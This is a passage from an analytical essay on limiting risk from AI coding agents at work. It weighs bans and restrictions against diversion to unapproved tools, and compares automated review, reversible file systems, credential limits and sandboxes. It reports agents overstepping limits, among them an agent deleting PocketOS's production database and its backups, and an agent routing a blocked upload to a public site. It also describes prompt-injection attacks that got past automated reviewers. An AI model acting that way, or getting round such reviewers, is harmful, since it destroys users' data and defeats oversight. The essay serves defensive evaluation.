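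It has less reason to be confident about *e*. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor was working on a problem in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, when it deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach other environments, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The founder later reported that the hosting company had recovered the data.

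A test environment therefore doesn't protect production unless someone has removed every credential that gives access to it. If forgotten tokens halved *e* to 0.45, *L* would rise to 0.62, which is still well below 1 but three times what the company expected.

The 5% diversion rate is also a guess. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work strict limits can block. The study ran 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 benchmark tasks, first with free access and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy allowed connections only to listed addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. It made seven of the tasks (8%) impossible. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

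*L* in the production example would be 0.25 if the 8% of tasks that were impossible all moved, and 0.45 if 18% moved. The restriction lowers total risk at both rates, as long as *k* really is 2. With *k* at 10, the same diversion rates give 0.88 and 1.91. Real diversion should be lower, because the benchmark policy restricted far more than one database and offered no test copy in exchange. But agents under the policy tended to run out of time or produce wrong answers instead of stopping early, so a developer might conclude that the approved agent is bad and move other tasks besides the blocked ones.

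The value of *k* may be a bigger problem. It compares a diverted task with an average one, but a restriction on production access mainly diverts tasks that need production, which were already the dangerous ones. Suppose these make up 5% of tasks and half of the original loss, so each has 10 times the average expected loss. If they all move to an agent that is twice as dangerous, *k* is 20 and they contribute a loss of 1.0, equal to the entire original loss. The remaining tasks add 0.05, for a total of 1.05. A restriction that seemed to remove four fifths of the loss would then slightly increase it.

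The test copy prevents this. If developers can do four out of five of these tasks on the copy, only 1% of all tasks move, and *L* falls to 0.29.

### Banning an agent

Under a full ban no tasks stay, so the first term of the formula is zero and *L* equals *dk*. If *k* is 3, the ban raises expected loss when more than a third of tasks move. If 40% move, *L* is 1.2, which means expected loss has risen by 20%.

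This estimate treats the other 60% of tasks as harmless, which favors the restriction, because people who do them by hand also make mistakes. If each task done by hand has an expected loss of 0.2, the total expected loss at 40% diversion is 1.32, and the break-even diversion rate falls from 33% to 29%.

The employer's records could show the opposite. If the employer detected all losses from the approved agent before the ban but detects only a third of those from unapproved agents, recorded loss falls from 1 to 0.4, and the ban appears to have removed 60% of the risk. Even if every task moved to unapproved agents and the true loss tripled, recorded loss would only return to 1, so with these numbers the records can't show that the ban increased losses.

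In a close parallel from password research, *SimPass* (Renaud and Mackenzie, 2013) points out that when one employee logs in with another's credentials, the record doesn't show it, so an audit might find the organisation's security satisfactory. The one-third detection rate here is an assumption.

An employer also needs to exclude unapproved use that the ban did not cause. Suppose staff gave the approved agent 1,000 tasks a week and unapproved agents another 500. After the ban, they give unapproved agents 800. The ban moved 300 of the 1,000 tasks, so the diversion rate is 30% and the loss is 0.9. Counting all 800 would give a rate of 80% and a loss of 2.4.

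The ban may, however, change the expected loss on the 500 earlier tasks. If it makes people hide their existing use, and hiding it raises the expected loss on each of those tasks from 3 to 3.5, the total rises by 250, or 0.25 for each task the approved agent used to do. The ban's effect then rises from 0.9 to 1.15. If the ban instead frightened some of those users into stopping, it would reduce the total.

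If about three quarters of banned tasks are diverted, as in the study of age checks on adult websites, a ban raises expected loss when those tasks become more than a third more dangerous than before. If only 20% are diverted, they would have to become more than five times as dangerous for the ban to raise expected loss.

### Prompts and automated review

Prompts and automated review can fail even when everyone stays in the approved agent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, users in the other sessions catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate, and those commands are equally common in both kinds of session, then users catch about 10% of them overall (0.75 × 13.6%). With the same amount of bypassing, automated review that catches 89% of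 dangerous commands in the other sessions would catch about 67% overall.

The two safeguards need different remedies. Ending bypassing would raise the protection that prompts provide only from 10% to 13.6%, because users miss most dangerous commands anyway. It would raise the protection that automated review provides from 67% to 89%.

Forbidding bypass mode would probably have a downside, since some users would switch to another agent. With *k* at 3, forbidding it under manual prompts lowers total loss only if fewer than 1.6% of tasks move to another agent as a result. Under automated review, the limit is 7.7%. An employer who forbids bypass mode but keeps manual prompts therefore gains very little protection and runs a real risk of increasing total loss.

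The 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Automated review did much worse in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the reviewer approved the deletion.

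| Check | Actions caught | Delivered protection if 25% bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts, clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% | 10% |
| Automated review, the same commands | 89% | 67% |
| Claude Code's reviewer, out-of-scope actions | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen Code's reviewer, out-of-scope actions | 20% | 15% |
| Codex's reviewer, out-of-scope actions | 7% | 5% |
| The three reviewers, with the limits stated | 74% to 92% | 56% to 69% |

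These reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and Yang and colleagues found no reliable sign that they blocked out-of-scope actions more often than permitted ones. Stronger models didn't consistently help. The main cause was missing information, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. When the researchers added one statement of the permitted scope to each request, the reviewers caught most of the same actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted ones.

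The results show that the 67% depends on the kind of mistake an agent makes. Automated review is much more dependable against an obviously destructive command than against a plausible one that the user never meant to allow. The last four rows don't show that people would do better. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague might catch an agent deleting them, or might approve the deletion unread, and nobody tested this. The samples are also small. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

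The bypass share could be too high or too low. It may have fallen now that automated review is the default, though perhaps not by much, since Anthropic didn't change the default for people who had already set their own. The 10% for prompts is probably too high, because broad allow rules still apply in sessions with prompts, while automated review ignores rules that would permit almost any command. If broad allow rules covered half of the dangerous commands in sessions with prompts, delivered protection would fall to 5%.

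Bypass sessions may also be more or less dangerous than average. If they contain 40% of the dangerous commands, automated review delivers 53%. If they account for only 10% of the danger because most of them run in disposable virtual machines, it delivers 80%.

### Which input changes the verdict most

A restriction with *e* at 0.9, *k* at 3, a diversion rate of 20% and no dropped tasks has an expected loss of 0.68. The table varies one input at a time over a range that seems plausible for agents at work.

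| Input | Starting value | Range | Expected loss over that range | Restriction becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per diverted task (*k*) | 3 | 1.5 to 10 | 0.38 to 2.08 | Above 4.6 |
| Diversion rate (*d*) | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.25 to 1.55 | Above 31% |
| Loss removed from staying tasks (*e*) | 0.9 | 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.00 | Below 0.5 |
| Dropped tasks (*a*) | 0% | 0% to 20% | 0.68 to 0.66 | Never |

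Over these ranges, *k* changes the result most, followed by diversion (*d*). The ranges are judgements, and raising the upper limit for *d* to 75% would put it first. Raising both *k* and *d* increases expected loss much more than raising either alone, because the formula multiplies them. Expected loss is 0.60 with *k* at 10 and *d* at 5%, 0.80 with *k* at 1.5 and *d* at 50%, and 5.05 with both at their upper limits.

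An employer can estimate *d* with the staggered introduction described earlier, but nobody has measured *k*. *k* combines how often diverted tasks cause harm with how serious the harm is, so it would be 3 if harm were twice as frequent and one and a half times as costly. IBM's 2026 figures imply that breaches involving shadow AI cost about 15% more than others, but this helps estimate only the cost of harm, not its frequency.

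The employer loses oversight of a diverted task, but the other agent may itself be safer, so *k* may not be above 1. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 5.83% of the time under automated review and 19.03% with full access.

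Taken at face value, the reported rates imply that prompt injection would succeed about 210 times as often against a user who moved from Claude Code in bypass mode to Codex with full access. If prompt injection made up a tenth of the original expected loss and nothing else changed, *k* would be about 22. Under the same assumptions, *k* would be about 0.9 for a user who moved in the opposite direction. An employer that bans the more vulnerable agent could therefore benefit when users switch to the other one.

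These numbers warrant caution because the seller of the better-scoring agent paid for the test, the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. They do show that *k* depends on which tool people switch to, so a single value for "shadow AI" can't be right.

Measuring *k* directly would take a lot of data. If serious incidents happen once in 10,000 tasks with the approved agent and three times as often elsewhere, 10,000 tasks in each group would produce about one incident and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even 100,000 tasks in each group would produce only about ten and thirty. Most employers could count dangerous commands more easily than losses, although more dangerous commands may not mean more losses.

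It is more practical to measure *d*, estimate *e*, and work out how dangerous diverted tasks would have to be to cancel the benefit:

*k*\* = 1 + *e*(1 − *d*)/*d*

With *e* at 0.9, the answer is 18 at 5% diversion, 4.6 at 20% and 1.9 at 50%. A security team may not know whether *k* is 2 or 4, but it can probably judge whether 18 is believable. A value that high may be believable if the restriction blocks the most dangerous tasks, as in the production example.

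Some restrictions should cause hardly any diversion because no task needs the permissions they remove. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such permissions. Its program runs a coding task with every requested permission, then reruns it with one permission removed at a time. If the result still passes the same tests, the task did not need the removed permission. The researchers built the program to detect malicious instructions in project files. It caught all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless files, at an average cost of 22 cents a file.

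An employer could use the same procedure on ordinary work. It would also have to test combinations of permissions, since a task may require one of two permissions but work with either. The results would cover only the tasks tested.

### Rare and irreversible harm

A restriction can lower average loss and still make a disaster more likely. Suppose a small company's agents cause 100 minor incidents a year that cost $1,000 each, and have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $110,000 a year. A restriction cuts minor incidents to 40, but it also moves some work to an agent with access to production, which raises the chance of the large loss to 0.4%. The expected loss falls to $80,000, but the chance of a loss that could bankrupt the company quadruples.

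The employer can account for this by applying the formula separately to losses the company could recover from and losses it could not. *e* and *k* may be completely different for unrecoverable losses. Prompts that catch many small mistakes may not stop a command that deletes a database and its backups, and a diverted task that is only slightly more error-prone may be far more dangerous if it has production access. An employer might reasonably reject a restriction that fails the test for unrecoverable losses, even if it passes the test for recoverable ones by a wide margin.

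Probabilities such as 0.1% are close to guesses, and a company that has never had a disaster can't tell from its own records whether its yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. This uncertainty favours restrictions that make the worst outcome impossible however often an agent attempts it, such as backups that no agent's credentials can delete. Anthropic makes some allowance for such harm by recommending that people check high-stakes production changes themselves, even though its results favour automated review.

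### The model behind a claim about prohibition

Canale and Soulis state that prohibition alone does not solve the problem, and cite a model of "bring your own AI", meaning employees' use of personal AI accounts for work. Bello and Hastings (2026), who present the model in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, conclude that prohibition leaves "residual risk levels close to those achieved through baseline solutions". The model does not represent how employees respond to a ban, so this conclusion is not important evidence for Canale and Soulis's statement.

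The model has five levels of governance, from "prohibition" to "optimized", and seven families of technical control, such as filters that stop confidential data leaving the network and gateways that block certain websites. Coverage, *T*, is the number of families in use divided by seven. Bello and Hastings then calculate a gap, which is the share of AI risks that existing governance frameworks do not enforceably cover. They judge that the frameworks cover about 92% of the risks on paper and assume that only a quarter of this coverage is enforceable when employees own the accounts. The starting gap is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.77. At each level, the gap is

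*G* = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9*T*)

At the prohibition level, the company has a written ban and no technical controls. *T* is zero, so the gap *G* stays at its starting value of 0.77. This result follows from the model's definition of prohibition as the baseline. The model would give the same gap for a company with no AI policy, or for one whose staff all obeyed the ban.

A ban that the company enforces by blocking websites would do better, because the gateway that blocks them counts as a control. The finding therefore applies only to written bans that companies don't enforce.

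In the earlier formula, a ban leaves risk unchanged when *dk* equals 1. That happens if every task moves and is just as dangerous as before, or if a third of tasks move and are three times as dangerous. Bello and Hastings argue, citing other work, that prohibition without a usable alternative turns visible use into hidden use. But their equations have no term for diversion or for people who comply, so their model adds no evidence for this claim. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe similar arguments in recent research that restrictive rules can encourage informal AI use.

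The same omission at the higher levels makes controls look better than they are. If we use the gap as a rough proxy for expected loss, *e* is 0.9*T*. The last column then shows how much diversion each level could tolerate if diverted tasks were three times as dangerous.

| Level | Control families | Gap | Implied *e* | Break-even diversion rate, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0% |
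| Awareness | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 6% |
| Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 16% |
| Integrated | 6 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 28% |
| Optimized | 7 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 31% |

If the controls drove 20% of use onto personal phones, the third level would leave the company worse off than no controls, with an expected loss of 1.09. The top level would still remove 32% of the loss, down from 90%. Some of these controls might divert little use, especially if the company also offered an approved tool, as Bello and Hastings recommend at the third level. Their model also leaves out the benefit of that tool, because it quantifies only technical controls.

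They tested whether their results held when they varied the assumed enforceable share from 15% to 40% and changed the weights in a separate overall score. The gap shrank with each level in every test, which was inevitable because each level adds controls and every control shrinks the gap by the same fixed amount. They did not vary the 0.9. They acknowledge that the direction of the trend is built in, and describe the model as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical".

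### Models that include workarounds

Password researchers have built models in which users respond to rules. *Measuring the Security Impacts of Password Policies Using Cognitive Behavioral Agent-Based Modeling* (Kothari, Blythe and colleagues, 2015) simulates a user who creates accounts at up to 48 services. The user picks the weakest password each service accepts until remembering them all becomes too hard. The user then starts reusing old passwords and, at a higher burden, writes new ones down. An attacker can break in directly, find a written password, or try a password stolen from another service.

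In the simulation, discouraging users from writing passwords down sometimes made security worse. Users who wrote passwords down readily had less to remember and reused fewer passwords. As users became more reluctant to write passwords down, they reused more and security fell. It recovered only when they wrote down very few. Kothari and colleagues suggest that an employer more worried about reuse than theft might give staff a card to write their passwords on.

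Stricter password rules did not have a consistent effect. Looser rules could be safer for users who could remember many passwords, because they left room for more distinct ones. Users who could remember few were already reusing passwords or writing them down, so the strictest rules tended to be best for them. Widespread workarounds therefore do not always call for a looser rule.

The simulation used only about 30 possible passwords and six trials per setting, and its authors say it needs more validation before anyone bases a policy on it. *Skeptic* (2020) used large databases of leaked passwords to rank 28 sets of password rules under different assumptions about what users do when a rule rejects their first choice. Its results were compatible with the simulation's, since under some of these assumptions certain rules made passwords less secure than having no rule.

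## Safeguards that users leave switched on

In the password models, stricter rules sometimes made security worse because of how users responded. A weaker safeguard that people keep using can likewise stop more harm than a stronger one they switch off. Several agent designs therefore try to reduce harm while asking users to make fewer decisions.

### Automated review in production

Claude Code's automated review checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans files, web pages and program output for planted instructions, and warns the agent if it finds any. A reviewer then judges the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. This keeps out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to approve something it shouldn't, and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.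 But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first quickly gives a yes or no, and Anthropic instructed it to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Anthropic's tests | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
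|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic runs both stages, which together catch 83% of real overreach and mistakenly block 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions. The first stage alone would catch 93.4% but mistakenly block 850. Running both is probably the right choice if mistaken blocks drive people away. If the first stage alone led users to move just over 11% of the dangerous work into bypass mode, and the two stages together led them to move none, the first stage alone would stop no more harm.

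In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. Control also returns to the user after the repeated blocks described earlier, but if the agent is unattended, Claude Code ends the session.

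The main evidence from real use is the earlier comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every severity level it tested.

Such a gap could come from the flagging as well as from users choosing their own mode. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 automated ones, perhaps because blocked actions attracted attention. The rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were, so outsiders can't rule this out.

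Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

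Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better test, because Anthropic had worked on the shared ones. If the reviewer had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 8% of them, so most of the improvement seems real. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

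### Outside tests and criticism

Independent results are less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested reviewers on dangerous tasks and on similar but harmless tasks called "safe twins". Claude Code's reviewer blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the researchers' own reviewer, which receives a report of each command's observed effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. Making a reviewer stricter was a poor substitute for the report. The researchers' reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it.

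The gain was much smaller on a second benchmark, where harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks, and the researchers were testing their own system. Their explanation is still plausible, because a reviewer that sees only the text of a routine build command is unlikely to detect that the command deletes the source code.

Access to more information doesn't help a reviewer if that information leaves out what the user has permitted. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer caught the smallest share of out-of-scope actions, even though it could read program output and look things up, which the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code could not do.

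Determined attackers are also a problem for automated review. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded under automated review. Three weeks after Anthropic published this result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that he said got past automated review 80% of the time. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the reviewer blocked the command.

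The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, later accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed planted instructions. That distinction would matter little to a user whose files leak. The test also used a fixed set of attacks that its designers had optimised against an older model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works.

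Willison agrees with Anthropic that automated review is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the safety claims. He notes that the reviewer still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Yan's experiment is another reason for caution, because automated review gave slightly less protection than having people decide on every action.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the agent and many customers pay more when it runs for longer. The evidence still supports automated review over bypass mode, and probably over manual prompts as most people use them, but it doesn't support replacing a careful person who checks a few serious actions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would also become the default in most of its other apps. Many people now relying on it will never have compared it with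 the alternatives.

### Making mistakes reversible

A reviewer has to predict whether an action will do harm, but a wrong prediction matters less if the user can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of lost and leaked files, built a file system called YoloFS on this principle.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and keeps working. After each command, it receives a list of the files that the command affected, and it can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. The agent can't accept its own changes, so at the end the user sees all the remaining ones and accepts or discards them.

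Undoing an agent's changes doesn't protect secrets the agent has already read. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can become a rule that covers every command that touches that file. Users then don't have to choose between allow rules that are too narrow and ones that are too broad.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it.

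In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and thought they were normal. One deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held back the deletion so the user could reject it, but the researchers didn't test whether users would. A person who approves prompts without reading them might accept a list of changes in the same way.

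The test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a strange deletion stood out. Real work can be much harder to check. In the researchers' speed test, a session on the Linux kernel ended with more than 100,000 files to accept. Nobody could review those one by one, so a useful summary would have to list the few unexpected changes first.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, YoloFS cut Claude Code's average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, because changes inside the project no longer needed approval. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when one has to leave it, also averaged 0.4 interruptions, so YoloFS isn't the only way to get a rate this low. A program answered all the requests in these tests and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the results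 show how often an agent would ask but not how well people would answer.

Many developers already use Git, a version-control program, to undo changes, but it misses files outside the project and files the user has set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. The agent can also delete Git's history. YoloFS covers these cases, but it runs only on Linux and can't recall an email or restore a remote database. Staging could in principle have reversed the overwriting and deletion in most of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, but not the leaks.

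### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent can also save the user's attention by asking for approval of a whole piece of work at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what to do before it changes anything. Reading ten plans a day, at an assumed two minutes each, would take 20 minutes, compared with the 26 minutes estimated for 200 permission prompts. It would also interrupt the developer ten times instead of 200.

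Users reject 39% of plans, so they do seem to engage with them, but a plan can look sound and leave out the dangerous step. For example, "Remove old branches" leaves open which ones, and the agent may not choose them until it is halfway through the work.

A more specific plan could help the automated reviewer too. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers caught most out-of-scope actions once the request included a single statement of what was permitted. A plan that names the three branches to delete would provide such a statement, and the user would have read it while thinking about the task. Combining specific plans with automated review looks promising, but none of the studies cited here tested it.

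Some researchers propose that software predict the user's answer instead. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in imagined situations, then trained a model to predict their choices. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when limited to high-confidence predictions. People's choices were fairly consistent and often resembled other people's, so a handful of earlier answers improved the predictions considerably.

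Even at the better figure, about one decision in 18 is wrong. That may be acceptable for sharing a home city with a travel site, but not medical records. The participants also answered questions about imagined situations, so their answers may reflect their real preferences better than a log of hurried approvals would. A model trained on such a log could do worse.

For a few actions, a firm block is simpler than a prediction. Anthropic's automated reviewer is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automated review or run the command personally. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar choices by Anthropic's customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid commands that delete whole folders. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stopped the reviewer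 from approving messages to other people.

These blocks use little of the compliance budget because people rarely run into them. They are also fairly easy to justify to staff, who understand why an agent shouldn't email a customer without being asked. However, these examples come from a vendor's success stories, and none of the companies published a measure of harm before and after the blocks were introduced.

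Firm blocks often fail when they depend on the wording of a command. Different commands can delete the same file, and a filter that recognises one may let the others through. Filters that checked a command's text rather than its effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Why credentials are a better place for a limit

A limit on credentials still applies when a user switches to another agent, because the database server checks only the permissions of the account making the request. But developers sometimes need the restricted access themselves, and an unapproved agent can then use their login.

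An employer can reduce this problem by splitting the developer's rights between two accounts. The everyday account can read the production database but not delete anything. For the rare deletion, the developer requests a second login that expires after an hour. The same limit then applies to any agent running under the everyday account, even one the employer doesn't know about. This inconveniences the developer a few times a year instead of 200 times a day.

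Read-only access protects data from deletion but not from leaking, because an account that can read customer records can also copy them. The protection against deletion fails if someone leaves a more powerful access token where the agent can find it, as happened in the PocketOS incident.

According to Vorwerck, Gusto connects its agents to the services they use through a proxy, a server that passes on only permitted requests, so the agents already have narrow rights before the reviewer considers anything. An unapproved agent could still avoid the proxy by connecting directly, unless the services accept connections only from the proxy.

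### Approved alternatives

Limits on accounts do little to stop an employee from pasting a contract into a personal chatbot. Official advice in the United Kingdom favours giving people something better to use. In September 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to reduce shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, told them that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended discussing openly which tools staff want and setting clear limits on how to use them safely.

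ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* misleadingly calls the same advice a crackdown. In the passages it quotes, the blame falls on policies that don't meet business needs. The NCSC wants employers to find out why people use unapproved tools and then provide secure alternatives. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* also takes the advice to mean that a ban alone is unlikely to work.

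The NCSC had said much the same about older technology. Its guidance *Shadow IT* explains that unapproved use normally comes from employees struggling with the official tools. In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, NCSC researcher Simon B (2023) adds that technical controls are only part of the solution. The advice is consistent with the interviews and surveys described earlier, but the coverage cites no measurement of how much unapproved use falls when employers follow it.

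Providing an approved tool would probably only partly reduce the use of unapproved ones. Most users of such tools in Microsoft's survey did not cite the lack of an approved one as a reason, and workers at the Australian operators kept using unapproved tools after Copilot was introduced. An approved tool that resembles the one people use at home would presumably attract more of them than one that came with the company's office software.

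None of the studies cited here measured a shift from personal to managed accounts. An employer that wants to measure it has to track use of both, because use of the approved tool can grow without replacing any use of personal accounts. If staff start giving a managed account 500 tasks a week while their use of personal accounts falls from 400 tasks to 300, at most 100 tasks have moved. The approved tool may be worth having for the other 400, but it hasn't made them safer, since nobody was giving them to an AI before.

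### Google's automatic enrolment in two-step verification

People accept some safeguards they didn't choose. In 2021 Google began automatically turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account. Kim (2022) reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google enrolled more than 150 million people and saw a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among them. Google separately required two-step verification for more than two million YouTube creators.

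Google has not explained the 50% figure very clearly. Kim's wording suggests a fall over time among the enrolled users, while 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled. The second comparison would be weaker if Google had first enrolled people who were already more careful. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* says Google didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised. Halving the breaches would protect 150,000 of the 150 million people a year if attackers had been taking over two accounts in every thousand annually, but only 1,500 if the rate had been two in every hundred thousand.

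Even so, a large reduction is credible, because the safeguard blocks a common attack and takes users little effort. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* describes the second step as a single tap on a phone. Users also had little reason to switch providers, since moving years of email would take far more effort than the tap.

Agent permission prompts have none of these advantages. They appear many times a day and require users to judge unfamiliar commands, and users can switch to a rival agent in a few minutes. Automated review is closer to Google's approach because it is on from the start and most users seldom notice it. A downloaded project also can't quietly turn it off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if the project's settings specify bypass mode, the session starts with manual prompts instead.

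### The case for stricter limits

Convenient safeguards can encourage people to trust agents with more work and access. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under automated review than under the previous default. One Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Garner Health gave the agent to all 550 employees and connected it to its customer records, support system and data warehouse.

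If automated review cuts the risk of each action by two thirds, total harm returns to its old level once agents take three times as many actions, and rises further if the new actions involve more sensitive systems. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions can't show whether this happens, because it gives the share of sessions with serious harm and not the total amount. The extra work has value, so an employer might reasonably accept the same total harm in return for three times the output. But the employer should make that tradeoff knowingly, and could easily overlook it when the rate of harm per session is falling.

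Advocates of strict limits also object to relying on a model's judgement at all. In March 2026 Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections that use AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature" and may allow an action they previously blocked. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default. Rehberger recommends sandboxing unattended agents, monitoring them, and denying them access to passwords.

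This argument is strongest for harm that nobody can reverse. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts to steal a company's customer list, and a reviewer has a 7% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the chance could be lower if an attack that failed once would always fail, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. If the agent can't reach the customer list, or can't communicate with the outside world, all ten attempts fail. For data like this, that protection can be worth losing some useful work.

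The usual objection to strict limits is that they send people elsewhere and, above the break-even diversion rate, do more harm than good. This objection is weaker against sandboxes than against approval prompts, because a well-fitted sandbox doesn't require the user to approve anything. Willison and Anthropic both want fewer approval prompts, and disagree mainly about what should replace them.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. If that person is a developer whose build has just failed, the quickest fix is to turn the sandbox off. An employer that wants strict limits to stay in place therefore needs someone else to maintain them, and to do so quickly enough that the developer can wait.
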